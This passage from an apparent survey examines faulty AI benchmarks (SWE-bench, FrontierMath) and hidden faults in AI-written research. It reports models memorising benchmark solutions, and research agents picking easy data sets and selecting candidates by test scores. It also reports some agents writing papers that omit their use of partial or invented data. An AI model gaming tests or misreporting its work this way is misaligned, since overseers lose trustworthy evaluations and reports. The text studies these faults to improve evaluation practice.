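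The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a good model often failed them. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. Those problems may have a different kind of fault, which is tests that accept wrong programs. Such tests are easy to pass, so an audit of failed problems will tend to miss them. OpenAI's figure is therefore mainly evidence about tests that reject correct programs.

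Models can sometimes pass a faulty test because they remember the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an option that the task didn't require but a later release of the software had introduced. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original tasks or repairs. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, so an AI research loop that pushed the score past that point might be selecting for memory.

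OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but that recommendation didn't last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. NeuronFeed reports that the audit covered all 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark, so about 220 would be broken. AI agents looked for suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each task the agents flagged. Unlike the 59.4%, the 30% figure applies to the whole public set, though faults in tasks the agents didn't flag may have been missed.

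OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement of the coding benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an interest in blaming failures on the tests, since that makes its models look better. But its report on the first audit describes two of the faulty tasks in detail and gives evidence that its own model had memorised answers, so readers can at least judge those examples themselves.

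Mathematical benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, not just those that models had failed. The share of wrong verdicts may have been lower, because an error in a problem doesn't always make its official answer wrong.

### Hidden faults in AI-written research

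A research system can also misuse a sound benchmark. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole projects, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, accepted only if it satisfied a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

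They looked for four faults:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 data sets whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five groups when it could see the best previous scores, but only 18.0% when it couldn't.
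- **Using the test answers in training.** Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a perfect rule should then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. They found no such peeking. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data or invented new data, and some of the resulting papers didn't mention it.
- **Choosing a flattering measure.** The systems could report either of two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which the researchers had deliberately lowered. They didn't consistently pick the better-looking result, but their choice could depend on which measure came first in the instructions.
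- **Reporting only the best result.** Luo and colleagues took five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. Both systems still favoured high test scores.

The last fault is serious because it comes from the systems' design. Each had a selection step with access to the test scores, so the test became part of the search. Developers could prevent this by hiding those scores until the system had chosen its final candidate. The preference for easy benchmarks is less clearly cheating, since the AI Scientist chose them before running any experiments. It may have taken a high previous score as a sign of a good data set.

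Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect the faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance if half the papers were faulty, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. The logs showed choices that the paper left out, such as which results the system had discarded.

In ResearchArena, a study by Chen, Wang and Qu, papers by the best AI agent scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR when automated reviewers saw only the manuscript. Reviews that also examined the code and data, and reviews by people, showed that this result was overstated.

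### What publication bias hides

Of the 90 papers on recursive self-improvement in the October audit, only one reported that its loop hadn't produced the intended improvement, and six reported mixed results. Loops probably fail more often than this. If 100 teams each tried a loop that does nothing, five might get a good result by luck. If only those five published, every available paper would report a success, and even careful reading wouldn't reveal the other 95 attempts.

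Selection can happen within a paper too. Eleven of the 90 papers reported the best result from any checkpoint on the evaluation benchmark. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark of AI agents that try to improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. Reporting only the peak would hide such a decline. An auditor also can't tell whether a paper that reports one run left out others that failed.

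The survey has the same problem, especially with work inside the leading AI companies. Luo and colleagues needed access to the internal selection step, so they tested open-source systems. Benchmark audits may be unrepresentative in another way, because people have more reason to examine a benchmark when its scores look suspicious. We therefore can't infer from the error rates for SWE-bench and FrontierMath how many problems are faulty in a typical benchmark.

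AI research systems may make publication bias worse. They learn from papers that overrepresent successes, so they could propose ideas that other groups have already tried and abandoned without publishing the failure. Publishing the logs of failed runs would help, as would registering experiments before running them, which makes it harder to drop a bad result. The developers of MedForge-RSI, a medical system in the October audit, registered their configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate.
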